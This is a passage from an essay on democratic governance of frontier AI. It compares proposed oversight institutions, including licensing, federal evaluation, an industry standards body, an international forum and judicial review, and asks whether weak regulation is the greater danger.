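Stronger democratic control can also leave companies less independent. If Congress required every developer to supply the military without restrictions, the rule would be public and made by elected politicians, but developers could no longer refuse. It seems easier to justify a law that forbids a company to sell a dangerous model than one that forces its engineers to build a weapon they object to. Congress could avoid much of this conflict by legislating limits on military use. Anthropic's chief executive suggested in June that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human oversight. A company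 that trusted such a law would have less reason to write its own limits into a contract.

Known rules can also conflict with shared benefit. "No foreigners" is a clear rule that any official can apply. A rule that admits the hospital in Toronto but keeps out a spy requires officials to judge each applicant, which brings back some of the discretion that known rules are meant to limit.

### Comparing the proposed institutions

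The heads of three developers published competing plans in June and July 2026. All three wanted independent testing before release and a US-led body, according to The Next Web. They disagreed about whether the government should make the final decision, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). OpenAI's federal proposal is a fourth design, and a special court could work alongside any of them.

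| Design | Who could stop a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency (Amodei) | The government | Officials could use it against critics |
| Federal evaluator (OpenAI's proposal) | Only the developer | A company could ignore a bad result |
| Industry-funded standards body (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) | Nobody at first; later, the body could in effect | It depends on the companies it tests |
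| International forum (Sam Altman of OpenAI) | Members could withhold models and markets | Rival states would have to join |
| Court that can hear secret evidence | A judge could review an official's order | It needs a case and a clear legal standard |

Amodei's proposed agency would work much like the FAA. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests for the risks he named in June. Officials could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This would do the most to make government act by known rules. But a licensing agency can fail, as the FAA did when it let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. A new AI agency would probably depend even more on the companies' experts.

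OpenAI's plan would eventually require the most capable models to go through a federal evaluation before public release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. The developer would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded, which would give the public more information than the current White House scheme does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs, including definitions of the thresholds, does not exist yet. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a Congress that disliked the plan could weaken it by underfunding the evaluators.

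Hassabis's plan attracted the most support within the industry. Fortune (2026) lists the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box among those who endorsed it. He based it on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Review would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective.

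FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, generally needs the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve its rules after public comment. Brokers can appeal its penalties to the commission and then to a court. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body might therefore need a government agency's review before it could block a release.

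Nguyen and colleagues see a conflict of interest if developers fund their own evaluators, similar to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards or defining what counts as safe. They would also tie each company's funding to long-term access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. The group prefers certifying a company's processes to certifying a single version of a model, because a test result can be out of date once the developer updates the model.

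None of the American designs gives foreigners much say. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept an American industry body as an international authority, and want to reserve seats for them. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* suggests that China is even less likely to follow one. Altman's forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, fits the principle of shared benefit better because countries that followed its rules would get access to models and markets, but it would also be the hardest to set up.

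A court could help with urgent secret orders like the recall. Federal judges can see classified evidence without a security clearance, but a company's lawyers cannot. Under a 1997 law, Britain uses "special advocates" in some national security cases. These lawyers have clearances and represent an excluded party in secret hearings, but they generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that party. An American version could let the Commerce Department act immediately but require it to defend the order before a judge within two weeks, with a technical expert on each side and a published summary. The judge would need a demanding standard of review, since a court that defers to nearly any national security claim adds little protection.

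These ideas could be combined in a licensing law with narrow grounds for refusal, published findings and quick judicial review. Such a law would serve the first two principles better than any one of the chief executives' plans. It would not have resolved the Pentagon dispute, because it would govern the release of models and that dispute was about the terms of a purchase.

### Whether too little pressure is the greater danger

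Some people think the main threat to these principles is governments doing too little. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that governments lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness, and should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive now makes a similar case. He supported transparency laws in 2025 as the best option available, but considers them inadequate and thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology.

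This view has good answers to the first two arguments against pressure. First, private power can also be arbitrary. If no law applies, a few executives decide what risks everyone else will bear, and Pettit's objection to living at someone else's mercy applies to them as much as to a cabinet secretary. Second, weak law can lead to worse government. As Just Security observes, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no way to deal with a dangerous model except a private order to one company.

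Shared benefit may also require more regulation. If someone started a pandemic with an AI model's help, the pandemic would cross borders, and most of its victims would have had no vote in the country that failed to prevent it.

The argument makes a strong case for general law, but it does not justify more unexplained orders. A new agency would also pose a political problem, because the officials who would run it belong to a government that a federal judge has found retaliated against a critic. Licensing would give them a new way to retaliate, by taking longer to review a disfavoured company's models. Amodei's safeguards against favouritism are therefore essential to his proposal, but in June he described them only in general terms.

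A new law would also have to restrict the powers officials already have, since testing with the government before release did not protect Fable from the recall. Unless Congress limits when officials can use export controls or procurement bans against a model that has passed review, a developer could receive the same kind of letter soon after obtaining its licence.
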